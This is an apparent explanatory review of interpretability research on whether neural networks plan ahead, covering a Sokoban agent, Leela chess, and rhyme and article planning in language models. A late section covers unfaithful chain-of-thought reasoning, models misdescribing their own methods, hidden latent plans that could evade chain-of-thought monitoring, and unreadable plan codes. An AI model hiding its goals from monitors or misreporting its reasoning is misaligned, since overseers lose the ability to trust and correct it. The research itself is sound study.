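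In the level with two equal routes, both routes are active at once, and the network selects one by comparing their activations. So, at least in simple cases, the network does hold competing partial plans that the 2024 study missed. The study's probes may have failed because they targeted the return, which depends on how many steps a plan takes. The activations used to choose between routes mostly don't track the number of steps.

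Taufeeque and colleagues compare these activations to a Q function, which gives the value of taking an action in a given state. Targets send positive values along a route, obstacles send negative ones, and the network chooses the direction with the stronger activation. But the agent loses 0.1 points with each step, so a true Q function would score a longer route lower. To test whether the activations do so, the researchers used a level with one route of 13 squares and another of seven. They set the starting activations so that each route was two squares short of completion. The network chose the longer route, although the six extra pushes would lose it 0.6 points. When they left the longer route three squares short and the shorter route two squares short, the network chose the shorter one.

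The network's usual preference for short routes therefore seems to come from a race. Routes grow at a limited speed, so the shorter one normally connects first and suppresses its rival. Taufeeque and colleagues write that the activations don't capture length at all, which can't be quite right, since the activations fade along very long routes on large boards. And the test with the longer route used a single handmade level. But the activations clearly don't measure the return that the agent was trained to maximise. (The researchers nevertheless count them as a learned value function, and on that basis call the network a mesa-optimiser, a system that itself searches for options that score highly on an objective it represents internally.)

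The 2025 study lists four components of a search algorithm. MuZero has all of them in a conventional form, while the Sokoban network has a looser counterpart to each:

| Component | MuZero | Sokoban network |
|---|---|---|
| **States** | One hidden state for each imagined position | Separate routes for each box, with no representation of the whole future board |
| **Transition model** | A function that returns the next hidden state | Kernels that extend a route by one square |
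| **Rule for what to explore** | A score that combines value, policy and number of visits | A preference for straight lines, plus heuristics that nobody has fully explained |
| **Way of choosing** | Visit counts, guided by estimated returns | Competition between activations |

Part of the dispute about search is over what the word means, and no further experiment on the network would settle that part. Everyone can agree that the network grows several pieces of route, weakens those that hit walls and keeps the strongest. This isn't search if search must visit imagined states one by one and give each plan a score, because the network never stores a single score for a route. The winner emerges as activations spread along the routes and settle. But it is search if a system only has to generate alternatives and select between them by where they lead. This broader usage seems more sensible here,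 because the activation at a junction depends on whether the route beyond it reaches a target or a wall. With that usage, the network meets even the 2024 definition for the route of a single box.

No experiment has yet settled whether the network searches over solutions to a whole level. A level with four boxes requires choosing which box goes to which target and in what order. The network might hold two complete solutions and compare them, or it might settle each box's route separately and repair conflicts as they appear. On one level, the agent tried indefinitely to put two boxes on one target, which suggests that any comparison of whole solutions is unreliable. A better test would use levels where every box has two good routes but only some combinations work. If the network compares whole solutions, changing its activations to make one combination impossible should make it switch to another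 complete combination, not just reroute the blocked box.

It is also unclear how much of the network's skill on hard levels comes from the procedure the researchers have explained. They showed most clearly that routes compete and that the network backs out of dead ends on levels they had built for the purpose, usually with one box. Choosing the order of the boxes matters most on hard levels, and the unexplained channels seem to contribute more there.

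## Do chess networks look ahead within a single pass?

The Sokoban network revises its routes over several ticks and keeps them from one move to the next. The network inside Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine, can do neither. It runs once on each position, outputs a probability for every legal move, and carries nothing over to the next position. Any lookahead therefore has to happen within its 15 layers.

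Leela normally uses this network to guide a tree search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, switched the search off and studied the network alone, which still plays far better than most amateurs. Unlike the DRC, this network was trained to match the results of searches that an earlier version of Leela had run. The chess experiments can therefore show whether a network can look ahead in a single pass, but not whether training on reward alone would produce that ability.

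### A knight sacrifice

Players can judge many chess positions without calculating, so Jenner and colleagues looked for positions where calculation matters. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a recorded best line for both sides. They kept a puzzle only if Leela gave at least 50 per cent probability to each of the solver's moves and a much smaller network gave none of them more than 10 per cent. The smaller network also had to predict the opponent's reply easily, so that the line was close to forced. This left 22,500 puzzles. In 83 per cent of them, compared with 47 per cent before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, often because the solver has sacrificed a piece there.

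In one of these puzzles, White has a single winning line:

1. White moves a knight to g6, where a pawn can take it.
2. Black takes the knight with the pawn, the only reply.
3. White moves a rook from d4 to h4, which is checkmate.

(Each side's turn counts as one move.) A player who only counted pieces would reject the first move, because it loses a knight. The network receives only the starting position, so if it relies on the rook's later move, it must represent that move internally.

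To look for such a representation, the researchers made a second version of the position with a small change at h6, on the same file as the rook's landing square. They chose changes that made Leela rate the winning move much lower but barely affected the smaller network's move ratings, so that simple rules of thumb would mostly miss them. Leela is a transformer network that keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. The researchers could therefore use activation patching, which here meant running Leela on the original position and overwriting the activations at one square, in one layer, with those from the altered position.

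In an early layer, patching did the most damage at h6, the only square where the two boards differ. In a middle layer it did the most damage at h4, where the rook will land, and in a late layer at g6, where the knight is about to go.

The pattern held across the whole set. The researchers measured damage by the fall in the log odds of the correct move, ln(p/(1 − p)). Patching the third move's landing square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. As a control, they took the most damaging other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square. Patching that square lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

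### From the third move back to the first

Squares exchange information through attention heads. For each square *i*, a head computes

out_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j,

where v_j is what it reads from square *j*, and a_ij is the weight that square *i* gives to it. Leela has 360 heads, each with 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights.

One head in layer 12, L12H12, had a much larger average effect than any other. It often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first's (from h4 to g6 in the example). Setting the single attention weight linking those two squares to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. But in puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares, zeroing the other weights had the larger effect.

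Other heads follow the way pieces move. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 heads that connect squares a knight's move apart, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. They suspected that the network uses these heads to work out what a piece will do after it has moved. To test this, they cut the links from the third move's landing square in the heads for the type of piece that moved there. They kept the link to the piece's starting square so that the network could still represent the move. In 60 per cent of the puzzles with longer lines, the log odds fell by at least 1.5. Cutting links in the heads for other pieces, or from a random square, had little effect.

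The best evidence that Leela uses something like a model of chess is that the heads relate a piece to squares it could attack from a place it hasn't reached yet. The designers supplied part of this knowledge, because the input for each square includes a list of the squares that some piece could reach from it in one move.

The researchers also trained a probe to find the third move's landing square. For each square *y*, it computes

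score(y) = h_yᵀ M h_t,

where h_y is the activations at *y*, h_t is the activations at the first move's landing square, and M is a learned matrix. After layer 12, the square with the highest score was correct in 92 per cent of puzzles, compared with 15 per cent for probes on an untrained copy of Leela. The untrained copy is a weak rival, however, because it knows nothing about chess. Probes on the small network that fails these puzzles would have made a tougher comparison.

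### Longer lines and rival moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the solver's third and fourth. Patching the fifth move's landing square affected the choice of first move in most types of puzzle. Probes could identify the seventh move only with low accuracy, though still better than on an untrained network, which suggests that seven moves is near the network's limit.

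Cruz also studied 609 puzzles in which Leela split its probability about evenly between two first moves. Disturbing the third move of one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. L12H12 seemed to carry information back along each line separately. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) likewise reported "parallel reasoning behavior" in Leela.

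These results suggest that the network represents several lines at once, but they don't show that it compares them before the final step. The move probabilities must add up to 1, so anything that lowers the probability of one favourite raises that of the other, even if the two lines never interact inside the network. In the Sokoban network, by contrast, researchers found the connections through which one route suppresses another.

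### Solutions the network finds and then drops

Jenner and colleagues examined only puzzles that Leela solves. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied its failures in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. They fed each layer's activations directly into the part of the network that scores moves, to get a provisional move from each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the winning move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not in the final output.

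Signs of look-ahead also appeared in these "forgotten" puzzles, but they were somewhat weaker. Probes identified the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, against 90 per cent in solved puzzles. The network usually dropped a sacrifice for a quieter move. Sandmann and colleagues found that its late layers increasingly favour safe play, and suspected that this preference overrides the solution. When they changed layer 13's activations to reduce the weight the network put on the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles.

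The intervention shows that caution affects these decisions, but it may do more than restore lost solutions. In a general set of puzzles, the network with the intervention also solved 34.4 per cent of those that no layer had solved before. Part of the gain may come from making the network more aggressive on puzzles where aggression helps.

The training target doesn't explain the failures. When run on the forgotten puzzles, Leela's training search devoted an average of 93.1 per cent of its visits to the winning move. Almost a quarter of these puzzles were mates in two, like the example above. A planner that had found a forced mate would have no reason to prefer a quiet move, so look-ahead is probably one of several influences on Leela's choice.

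### Storing the results of search

Amortisation means doing a calculation once and using the result many times. An ordinary chess engine searches again at every position. In amortised planning, the searching happens during training, and a network learns to predict the results. During play, it predicts without searching. The network must do more than look up stored answers, because almost every game soon reaches positions that weren't in the training data.

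Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how far this can go. They took 10 million games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine at the time, evaluate every legal move in every position for 50 milliseconds. On a single processor, these 15.3 billion evaluations would have taken about 24 years. The researchers converted Stockfish's score *c*, in hundredths of a pawn, into a chance of winning:

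win% = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368c)).

A transformer with 270 million parameters and 16 layers learned to predict the percentage chance of winning. An advantage of one pawn, for example, corresponds to a 59 per cent chance. To choose a move, the transformer runs once for each legal move and picks the one with the highest predicted chance.

The researchers played it against other engines and gave them all the same 10,000 puzzles:

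| Player | Search during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Transformer, 270 million parameters** | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| **Leela, policy network only** | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| **Leela, 400 simulations per move** | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| **Stockfish, as used for training** | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
| **Stockfish, 1.5 seconds per position** | Yes | 2935 | 100% |

The transformer learned a great deal from its teacher but remained about 400 rating points behind it. At that gap, the weaker player can expect to score about 9 points in 100 games. Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether a larger network would close the gap. When *CHSM8* (2026) independently rated their networks against a weakened Stockfish, the 136-million-parameter version rated higher than the 270-million-parameter one.

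The large transformer reached a Lichess rating of 2895 against people in fast games, which is grandmaster level, with a little help from Stockfish. Its training data gave every forced mate a winning chance of 100 per cent, so its predictions didn't distinguish a mate in three from a mate in five. It also had no memory of its earlier moves, so it could switch between winning plans without finishing any of them. The researchers therefore used Stockfish to choose among the transformer's top five moves when all five had predicted winning chances above 99 per cent and Stockfish's evaluations agreed.

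Like MuZero's policy network, this network learned from search, but that doesn't show whether it carries out a shortened search of its own during play. Ruoss and colleagues tested networks of different depths with the same number of parameters on a smaller set of puzzles. The network with 4 layers solved 40.5 per cent, while those with 8, 16 and 32 layers solved 79.5, 81.3 and 79.5 per cent. That fits a calculation that needs several steps in sequence, but the network with 2 layers solved 54.7 per cent, more than the one with 4.

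*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports a related effect in a network that takes a skill level as an input. Raising the level shifted computation to deeper layers, which the paper compares to the way people plan further ahead as they improve. But the deeper layers could also be evaluating the current position more accurately.

### A planning procedure or learned tactics?

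The knight sacrifice could come from a learned pattern of sacrificing a knight on g6 whenever a rook can then reach h4. To apply that pattern, the network would have to check h4, so patching h4 would spoil the move. Patching alone therefore can't show whether the network used a pattern or calculated the move. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot settle whether Leela plans or does "sophisticated pattern matching".

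One reason to think the network has learned a general procedure is that it reuses the same parts in different situations. The same rook heads work for any square the rook will land on, and L12H12 responds to the same arrangement of landing squares whether it occurs in moves one to three or in moves three to five. Performance on unfamiliar positions also supports this. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270-million-parameter network to copy Stockfish's moves after removing certain kinds of position, such as those with three white queens, from the training data. That network solved 54.7 per cent of puzzles of the excluded kind, against 58.8 per cent of ordinary ones.

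Other findings favour a stock of tactics. L12H12 matters most when the opponent captures on the square where the first move landed. When the reply landed elsewhere, Cruz found no head with a strong effect in puzzles of three moves. Some heads were more important in lines that end in checkmate and others in lines that don't. The opponent's landing squares had no significant direct effect of their own in any type of puzzle, although a general planner would have to predict the replies. (In these puzzles the replies are nearly forced, so the network may have had little to work out.)

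The network that Mészáros and colleagues trained also did worse in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions. It finished above the second-weakest of five handicapped versions of Stockfish in standard chess, but slightly below that version in Chess960. Stockfish searches in both games, so it depends less on familiar arrangements. The result applies only loosely to Leela, which is much stronger, and nobody has shown that the weaker network looks ahead.

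The evidence best supports the view that Leela has learned to look a few moves ahead along forcing lines, using parts of its network that work for many pieces and squares but not for every kind of position. This is more than memorising combinations but less than a procedure that can follow up any move.

A stronger test would be to make the chess network represent a different third move and check whether it switches to the first move that prepares it. Researchers did the equivalent in Sokoban, where they wrote a new route into the network and the agent followed it. Neither Jenner and colleagues nor Cruz tried this in chess. If it worked in positions unlike any familiar combination, it would be much more likely that the network uses a general procedure.

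## Do language models plan ahead?

The chess network starts from scratch on every position, but a language model can reuse its earlier computation. It runs one forward pass for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes, and in each pass its attention heads can read the activations from all the earlier tokens. A language model could therefore form a plan in one forward pass and carry it out over many later ones.

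It is not obvious why a language model would learn to plan ahead. Developers first train the model to predict the next token of existing text, scoring each prediction separately. Yet probes can sometimes use a model's activations to predict words several tokens ahead. The model might be preparing those words, or the information it needs for the next word might happen to predict later words too.

### Preparation or breadcrumbs?

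Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call these two possibilities pre-caching and breadcrumbs. In pre-caching, the model computes something because it will help with later tokens, even though it doesn't help with the next one. With breadcrumbs, the model computes only what helps with the next token, and later passes reuse the results. For example, recognising that a text is a recipe helps to predict both the next word and the word ten places on.

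Ordinary training does encourage pre-caching. Let ℓ_j be the error in the prediction at position *j*, and let θ_i be the copy of the weights that the model uses at position *i*. (All the copies are identical, but it helps to track them separately.) The gradient that training follows is

∇ℓ = Σ_i Σ_{j≥i} ∇_{θ_i} ℓ_j.

The terms with *j* = *i* improve the prediction at the current position. The terms with *j* > *i* change the computation at position *i* to improve later predictions, which can work because later positions read from earlier ones. Wu and colleagues tested training without the *j* > *i* terms, which they call myopic training. A myopic model can still read its earlier activations, but training never shapes them for later use.

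They first built a task that rewards preparation. The network receives a series of random numbers. At each position, it usually has to repeat the current number, but with probability *p* it has to add up the sines of ten times each of the previous ten numbers. A two-layer network struggles to compute ten sines at once, but does much better if it computes one at every position and adds them up when asked. The scaled error was between 0.003 and 0.096 with ordinary training, depending on *p*, and between 0.97 and 1.26 with myopic training. Always answering zero gives an error of 1.26. The network with ordinary training computed the sines in advance even when *p* was 0.01, which gave each sine about a 90 per cent chance of never being needed (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90).

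Wu and colleagues got a different result when they trained 124-million-parameter versions of GPT-2, an early language model, on English text. The average prediction error was 3.28 with ordinary training, 3.40 with myopic training, and 5.33 for a version that couldn't read earlier positions at all. Access to earlier activations reduced the error by 2.05, but only 0.12 of that, about 6 per cent, depended on training the model to prepare, so most of the benefit came from breadcrumbs. Pre-caching mattered more in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, but those models had ordinary training before their myopic training, so the comparison isolates the effect of myopic training less well.

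Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a larger effect in tiny models trained on children's stories. The error was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training, so the importance of preparation doesn't depend on size alone. They also described a third way for a model to acquire information that it doesn't need yet. A model uses the same weights at every position, so a feature it learns because it is useful at some positions will also appear at others.

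Rofin and colleagues then studied Google's Gemma 2 by removing one feature at a time. A feature is a pattern of activation that usually represents a single concept. For each feature, they divided the effect of its removal on later predictions by the effect on the next one. If pre-caching explained why future words can be read from the model's activations, features with a high ratio should have been the most useful for reading them. Instead, those features were less useful than the others at distances of up to five tokens. The researchers call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

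That conclusion is reasonable for ordinary text, where few words depend on a particular later word. A better place to look for planning is a task where the writer has to know the ending to write the middle.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

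The researchers expected the model to improvise, writing most of the line before choosing a last word that rhymes and makes sense. To check, they built a second network that imitates the model but consists of more interpretable features, and traced which features led to "rabbit". Features for the sound at the end of the first line had already activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line.

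The researchers then changed these features in the original model:

- **Suppressing "rabbit".** The model became more likely to end the line with "habit", and the words leading up to it changed as well. One such line was "His hunger was a powerful habit".
- **Adding another word.** They added the features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the added word in 70 per cent of cases. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, it normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".
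- **Changing the place.** In the carrot couplet, swapping the planned word for "green" had an effect only at the line break.

The "rabbit" features activated features for comparisons, which help explain the word "like" earlier in the line. A habit of ending lines with a rhyme would not explain why the middle of the line changes. Researchers haven't yet reported an experiment of this kind in chess.

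The evidence comes from one model, whose weights are not public. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. One line they print for the "rabbit" experiment ends with "a timid hare", so the features may represent the animal as well as the word.

The plan is also less detailed than a Sokoban route. It specifies one future word, and nobody has shown that the activations on the line break contain the sequence of words leading to that word. "Rabbit" and "habit" are both candidates, as in a search, but the experiments don't show that the model compares the lines each would produce. It therefore remains unclear whether the model plans by Bush and colleagues' definition, which requires the agent to evaluate its plans.

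### Working back from "accountant" to "an"

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) turned the rhyme result into a general definition. Latent planning takes place in a model's activations and doesn't appear in its text. They require an internal representation of a future word or concept that meets two conditions:

- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to produce that word or concept later, at least two tokens ahead.
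- **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to write a context that leads up to it.

Being able to read a future word from a model's activations isn't enough to show that the model plans ahead, because a model that always counts 2, 4, 6, 8 has a predictable future without planning anything. Forward planning alone isn't enough either, because the model may not have to work back from the future word to choose the words before it. While reading "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and that representation may cause it to write "Austin" two words later. But the word in between, "is", would be the same for any capital.

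The choice between "a" and "an" does require this. Hanna and Ameisen gave models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", but the model has to write the article first, and the correct article depends on the noun. In the largest model they studied this way, from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family, the process was roughly as follows:

1. The description activates features for "accountant" while the model is still processing "is".
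2. Those features activate others that favour the word "an".
3. The model writes "an", and on the next pass it writes "accountant".

They compared models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. "A" is the more common article, and all five models usually produced it when it was correct. The two smallest models wrote "a" even when "an" was correct. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models got some of the "an" cases right, and only the largest model got more than 80 per cent of them right.

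The researchers tested whether the noun features caused these choices by setting them to zero where a model had chosen correctly and multiplying them by five where it had chosen wrongly. Where "an" was correct, removing the features made it less likely, and strengthening them made it much more likely. Neither change had much effect where "a" was correct. So the models seem to write "a" by default and to rely on the planned noun when the correct article is "an".

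There are two simpler explanations. The first is that the "accountant" features might directly make "an" more likely because the two words often occur together. But when Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features, changing the "accountant" features had much less effect, so most of their influence passed through intermediate steps. The second is that the model might treat "an accountant" as a single unit and so have nothing to plan. Hanna and Ameisen addressed this with sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model has to choose between "is" and "are" before it gives the number, and "is 1" is much less likely to be a stored phrase. Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could work out the number but didn't use it early enough to choose the right verb, so they wrote things like "there are 1 dog". A similar test with Spanish articles was less successful.

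These experiments are convincing about the mechanism, but the plans in them extend only one word past the next. Couplets allowed the same models to plan further ahead. The 14-billion-parameter model found an exact rhyme for about 60 per cent of first lines, but it usually began the second line with little sign of planning. Near the end of the second line, features that mark the approaching end of a line made the model attend back to the last word of the first line and retrieve its sound.

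Hanna and Ameisen then weakened the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for another. The larger models switched to the new rhyme up to about 40 per cent of the time, which meets the forward condition. The words in the middle of the line changed too, but they didn't make the new rhyme more likely. With the new rhyme's features still strengthened, the model was as likely to produce that rhyme after the original line as after the altered one. In a few couplets, features for a specific word, such as "night", did become active just before the model wrote "in the night". Planning in these models therefore seems to cover short phrases more than whole lines.

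### Do smaller models plan their rhymes?

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) were more willing to credit models with planning. They tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and found what they call implicit planning in all of them.

Their method doesn't require searching for features. They average the model's activations at the end of first lines that rhyme with, say, "light", subtract the average for lines that rhyme with "sing", and multiply the difference by 1.5. Adding the result to the activations at a single token should change the second line's rhyme. One model followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". After this change, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

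To check whether the middle of the line prepares the ending, the researchers removed the first line and the last word, then asked the model to finish what was left. If "bathed in a golden" leads naturally to "light", a model that can't see the first line should still often supply that word. Every model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance. Lines that had been steered towards a new rhyme led to that rhyme about as reliably as ordinary lines led to theirs.

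In a second task, the models answered questions with nouns that take either "a" or "an". In all 23 models, steering at the question mark towards a different noun also changed how often the model used each article.

These results partly conflict with those from Qwen-3, but the tests also set different standards. Maar and colleagues count any preparation above chance, even a phrase like "a golden" just before the final word. Hanna and Ameisen compared the altered line with the original and looked for an advantage. A model that sets up only its last few words could pass the weaker test and fail the stronger one. In the article task, Maar and colleagues inserted information about the noun, whereas the smallest Qwen-3 models had to activate it themselves and rarely did, so a model may be able to use a plan that it wouldn't have formed.

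Maar and colleagues could change the rhyme in every model by altering the last word of the first line. But a model that doesn't plan its rhyme would respond in the same way, because it would use that word to choose a rhyme when it reached the end of the second line. Intervening at the line break is a better test of whether a model prepares its rhyme in advance, and it had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 27 billion.

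*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) examined this difference in Qwen-3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. Probes could detect the coming rhyme at the line break, more clearly in the larger models. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations there with those from a line with a different rhyme. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, up to 63 per cent of second lines used the new rhyme. In the other models, almost none did, although the same replacement at the last word of the first line worked well.

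So most of these models carried readable information about the rhyme at the line break but made little use of it. A weak effect could have been hidden, because the models could still read the original rhyme from the last word. In the Gemma model, influence moved from the last word to the line break at about the 30th layer, and five attention heads accounted for about 90 per cent of the effect. The 63 per cent figure comes from only five pairs of prompts, with a margin of error spanning 48 to 78 per cent.

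Even in the Gemma model, the line break may hold only a copy of the sound to rhyme with. Claude 3.5 Haiku provides stronger evidence of planning, because specific words were active at the line break and influenced the wording of the next line. How far ahead a model prepares probably depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models*, a 2025 paper, found that information about future tokens faded quickly in text generated from simple grammar rules but lasted longer when models had to find a path through a graph.

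### How training can hide the need to plan

Path-finding is a useful test because researchers can control how far ahead a model has to look. Take a graph with a centre, S, and two branches, S–A–B–C and S–D–E–F. The model receives the connections in random order, along with the starting point S and a goal, F, and has to write the path S, D, E, F. The first move is the hard part because A and D look equally good from S, and the model can only work out which is right by tracing the path back from F through E to D.

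Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, showed how standard training can fail on this simple problem. In training, the model predicts each token after seeing the correct tokens before it, which is called teacher forcing. Once the training example has supplied D, the model can predict E by finding D in the list of connections, and it can predict F in the same way, all without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the "Clever Hans cheat", after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues.

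The shortcut doesn't help with the first move, the one that requires planning. But once the model learns the shortcut, the other steps no longer provide a training signal that might have taught it to trace the path, so it has to learn the whole procedure from the first move alone. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) reports that three models, including one that wasn't a standard transformer, did no better than chance even with two branches of length five.

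When Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models without showing them the correct earlier tokens, the shortcut disappeared and some of the models learned the first move. This didn't work consistently, but the successes suggest that the earlier failures were due at least partly to the training method, not just the models' capacity.

Teacher forcing may weaken the pressure to plan in ordinary text too. If a model predicts "a" where the text has "an", it is still given "an" when it predicts the next word, so the mistake doesn't affect later predictions. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models trained by reinforcement learning on their own outputs may face more pressure to plan, because they have to continue from their mistakes.

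### How many steps fit in one pass?

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) used the same kind of graph to measure how deeply models can learn to plan without writing anything down. They asked only for the first move, which removes the shortcut. Each graph had between two and ten branches, and its depth was the number of connections from the centre to the goal, so the example above has a depth of three. They trained each model on a single depth, using only the correct first move as the target.

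| Model | Preparation | Greatest depth |
|---|---|---|
| **Small transformer, 1.6 million parameters** | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| **Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters** | Fine-tuned on the task | 3 |
| **Qwen 3, 32 billion parameters** | Fine-tuned on the task | 5 |
| **GPT-4o** | Fine-tuned on the task | 5 |
| **GPT-5.4, with written reasoning turned off** | Examples in the prompt | 7 |

These figures are generous, because a model counted as reaching a depth if it did detectably better than chance with at least one number of branches. The researchers could not fine-tune GPT-5.4, so its true depth may be greater than seven. Larger models handled graphs with many branches much better than the small transformer but gained little depth, with GPT-4o reaching two steps further than the 1.6-million-parameter model.

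The limit applies mainly to discovering the procedure. Models trained on depths of six, seven or eight never did better than guessing, but models trained on shallower graphs learned a procedure that still worked to some degree at depths of up to eight. In the small transformer, attention concentrated along the path from the goal back to the centre, which suggests that the model traced the path backwards.

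Other training methods overcome the limit. Xu and colleagues cite Saparov and colleagues (2025), who found that small transformers handled at least 15 steps after training on a mixture of shallow and deep problems. Training only on graphs of a fixed depth doesn't reward a model for tracing half the path. With a mixture, the model can learn a short trace first and then extend it, much as a network in the five-cell corridor could learn one sweep at a time.

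For this reason, the results don't establish how deeply language models plan in general. Real text and real tasks mix easy and hard problems, and they contain clues that make a full trace unnecessary. Xu and colleagues argue that a limit in such a clean case is still informative, and they doubt it will suddenly disappear in stronger models. Their tests cover models up to March 2026. The results best support the narrower conclusion that when a problem requires many hidden steps and only the final answer is rewarded, making the model bigger has been a poor substitute for better training.

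Writing the steps down made the problem easy. Models trained to write out the path from the goal back to the centre solved graphs of depth 20, the deepest tested, after only 20 training updates.

### When the model writes its plan down

Many current models write a chain of thought, which is reasoning that comes before their answer or action. Each token they write becomes input for the next pass, so a model that can take only a few steps in one pass can take many by writing down intermediate results. The text works somewhat like the Sokoban network's memory, except that people can read it.

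A plan in a chain of thought is explicit, but the world model behind it may still be implicit. Suppose a language model is playing in the small Sokoban room and writes that pushing the box right would leave it stuck against the wall. This sentence predicts the result of a move, as a simulator would, but it comes from the same weights that choose the moves and isn't guaranteed to follow the rules of the game. If the system instead ran a Sokoban program to check the push, it would be planning with an explicit model.

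When a model writes a poem, choosing a word just adds it to the text. To plan actions in an office, a computer system or a game such as Sokoban, the model has to know how something outside the text will respond. Next-token training may teach this knowledge unevenly. Rofin and colleagues found that a network trained on moves from the board game Othello represented squares that affected the next legal moves better than squares that didn't. But a planner might need to know about those other squares a few moves later.

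A model's written plan may also differ from the one that drives its behaviour. Maar and colleagues cite experiments by Turpin and colleagues (2023) in which hints biased models towards wrong answers, and the models often wrote reasoning that justified those answers. Chen and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in newer reasoning models. Maar and colleagues interpret this as latent planning, in which the model settles on an answer first and then writes reasoning that leads to it. A reader's comment on *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's post about the Claude experiments, compares this to rhyming. On this view, the model can work back from a wrong sum as it can from the rhyme word "rabbit".

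A model's account of its own method can be wrong even when its answer is right. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by estimating the size of the total along one internal pathway and working out the last digit along another. When Lindsey and colleagues asked how it got 95, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Reasoning written before an answer might guide it, but the model gave this explanation afterwards, so the explanation could not have guided the calculation.

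The chain of thought is more likely to matter when the model can't solve the problem without it. On a graph of depth 20, a model that couldn't find the path in one pass would have to use the steps it wrote. Xu and colleagues cite work by Emmons and colleagues (2025) suggesting that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a task makes it necessary. They argue that limits on latent planning are therefore a reason to monitor a model's chain of thought for signs of harmful intentions. Hanna and Ameisen worry that models with strong latent planning could pursue hidden goals without revealing them in text. They saw little complex planning in Qwen-3, but the ability grew with model size.

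A plan can also appear in a model's output without being readable. In *iCLP*, Chen and Niu (2026) summarised successful reasoning as short written plans, compressed each plan into a few codes from a set of 2,048, and trained models to write the codes before their ordinary reasoning. They report that this improved average accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems by more than 10 per cent over the original models and used about 10 per cent fewer tokens than ordinary written reasoning. Chen and Niu call these plans latent, but the model writes the codes in its output, so someone monitoring the text would see that there was a plan without knowing what it was.

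Researchers can test whether a written plan guides a model by editing the plan. If the plan is to fetch a key and then open a door, and the experimenter reverses the steps, a model that relies on the plan should try the door first or correct the order. If such edits never change the model's actions, the plan probably doesn't guide them.

### What planning benchmarks and long tasks reveal

Planning benchmarks test whether a model can produce a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Maar and colleagues cite three studies, from 2023 to 2025, that found language models have limited explicit planning ability. They also cite Kambhampati and colleagues (2024), who argue that a system that spends the same amount of time on each token can't be doing principled reasoning.

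This argument counts against unlimited planning in a single pass, because a fixed amount of computation can cover only so many steps. But planning a limited number of steps is still planning, and a model can do more computation by writing more tokens. The benchmark results from those years also don't settle what newer models can do.

A high score on a planning benchmark would not show that a model looks ahead. Xu and colleagues point out that simple rules of thumb can do reasonably well on Blocksworld, a common benchmark that asks for a sequence of moves to rearrange stacks of blocks. They therefore chose graphs whose branches all look alike. A model with a low score may be unable to look ahead, but it may instead be wrong about what an action does or lose track of a plan that was good at the start.

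Success on a long task also doesn't show that an agent planned the whole task. Suppose an agent built from a language model completes a programming project that would take a person a day. It must have chosen many useful actions and recovered from its mistakes, which may be all a prospective user needs to know. But it could have done so by running the program, reading the error message and making an obvious correction, hundreds of times over. The agent would learn the effect of each correction by running the program, so it wouldn't have to predict it.

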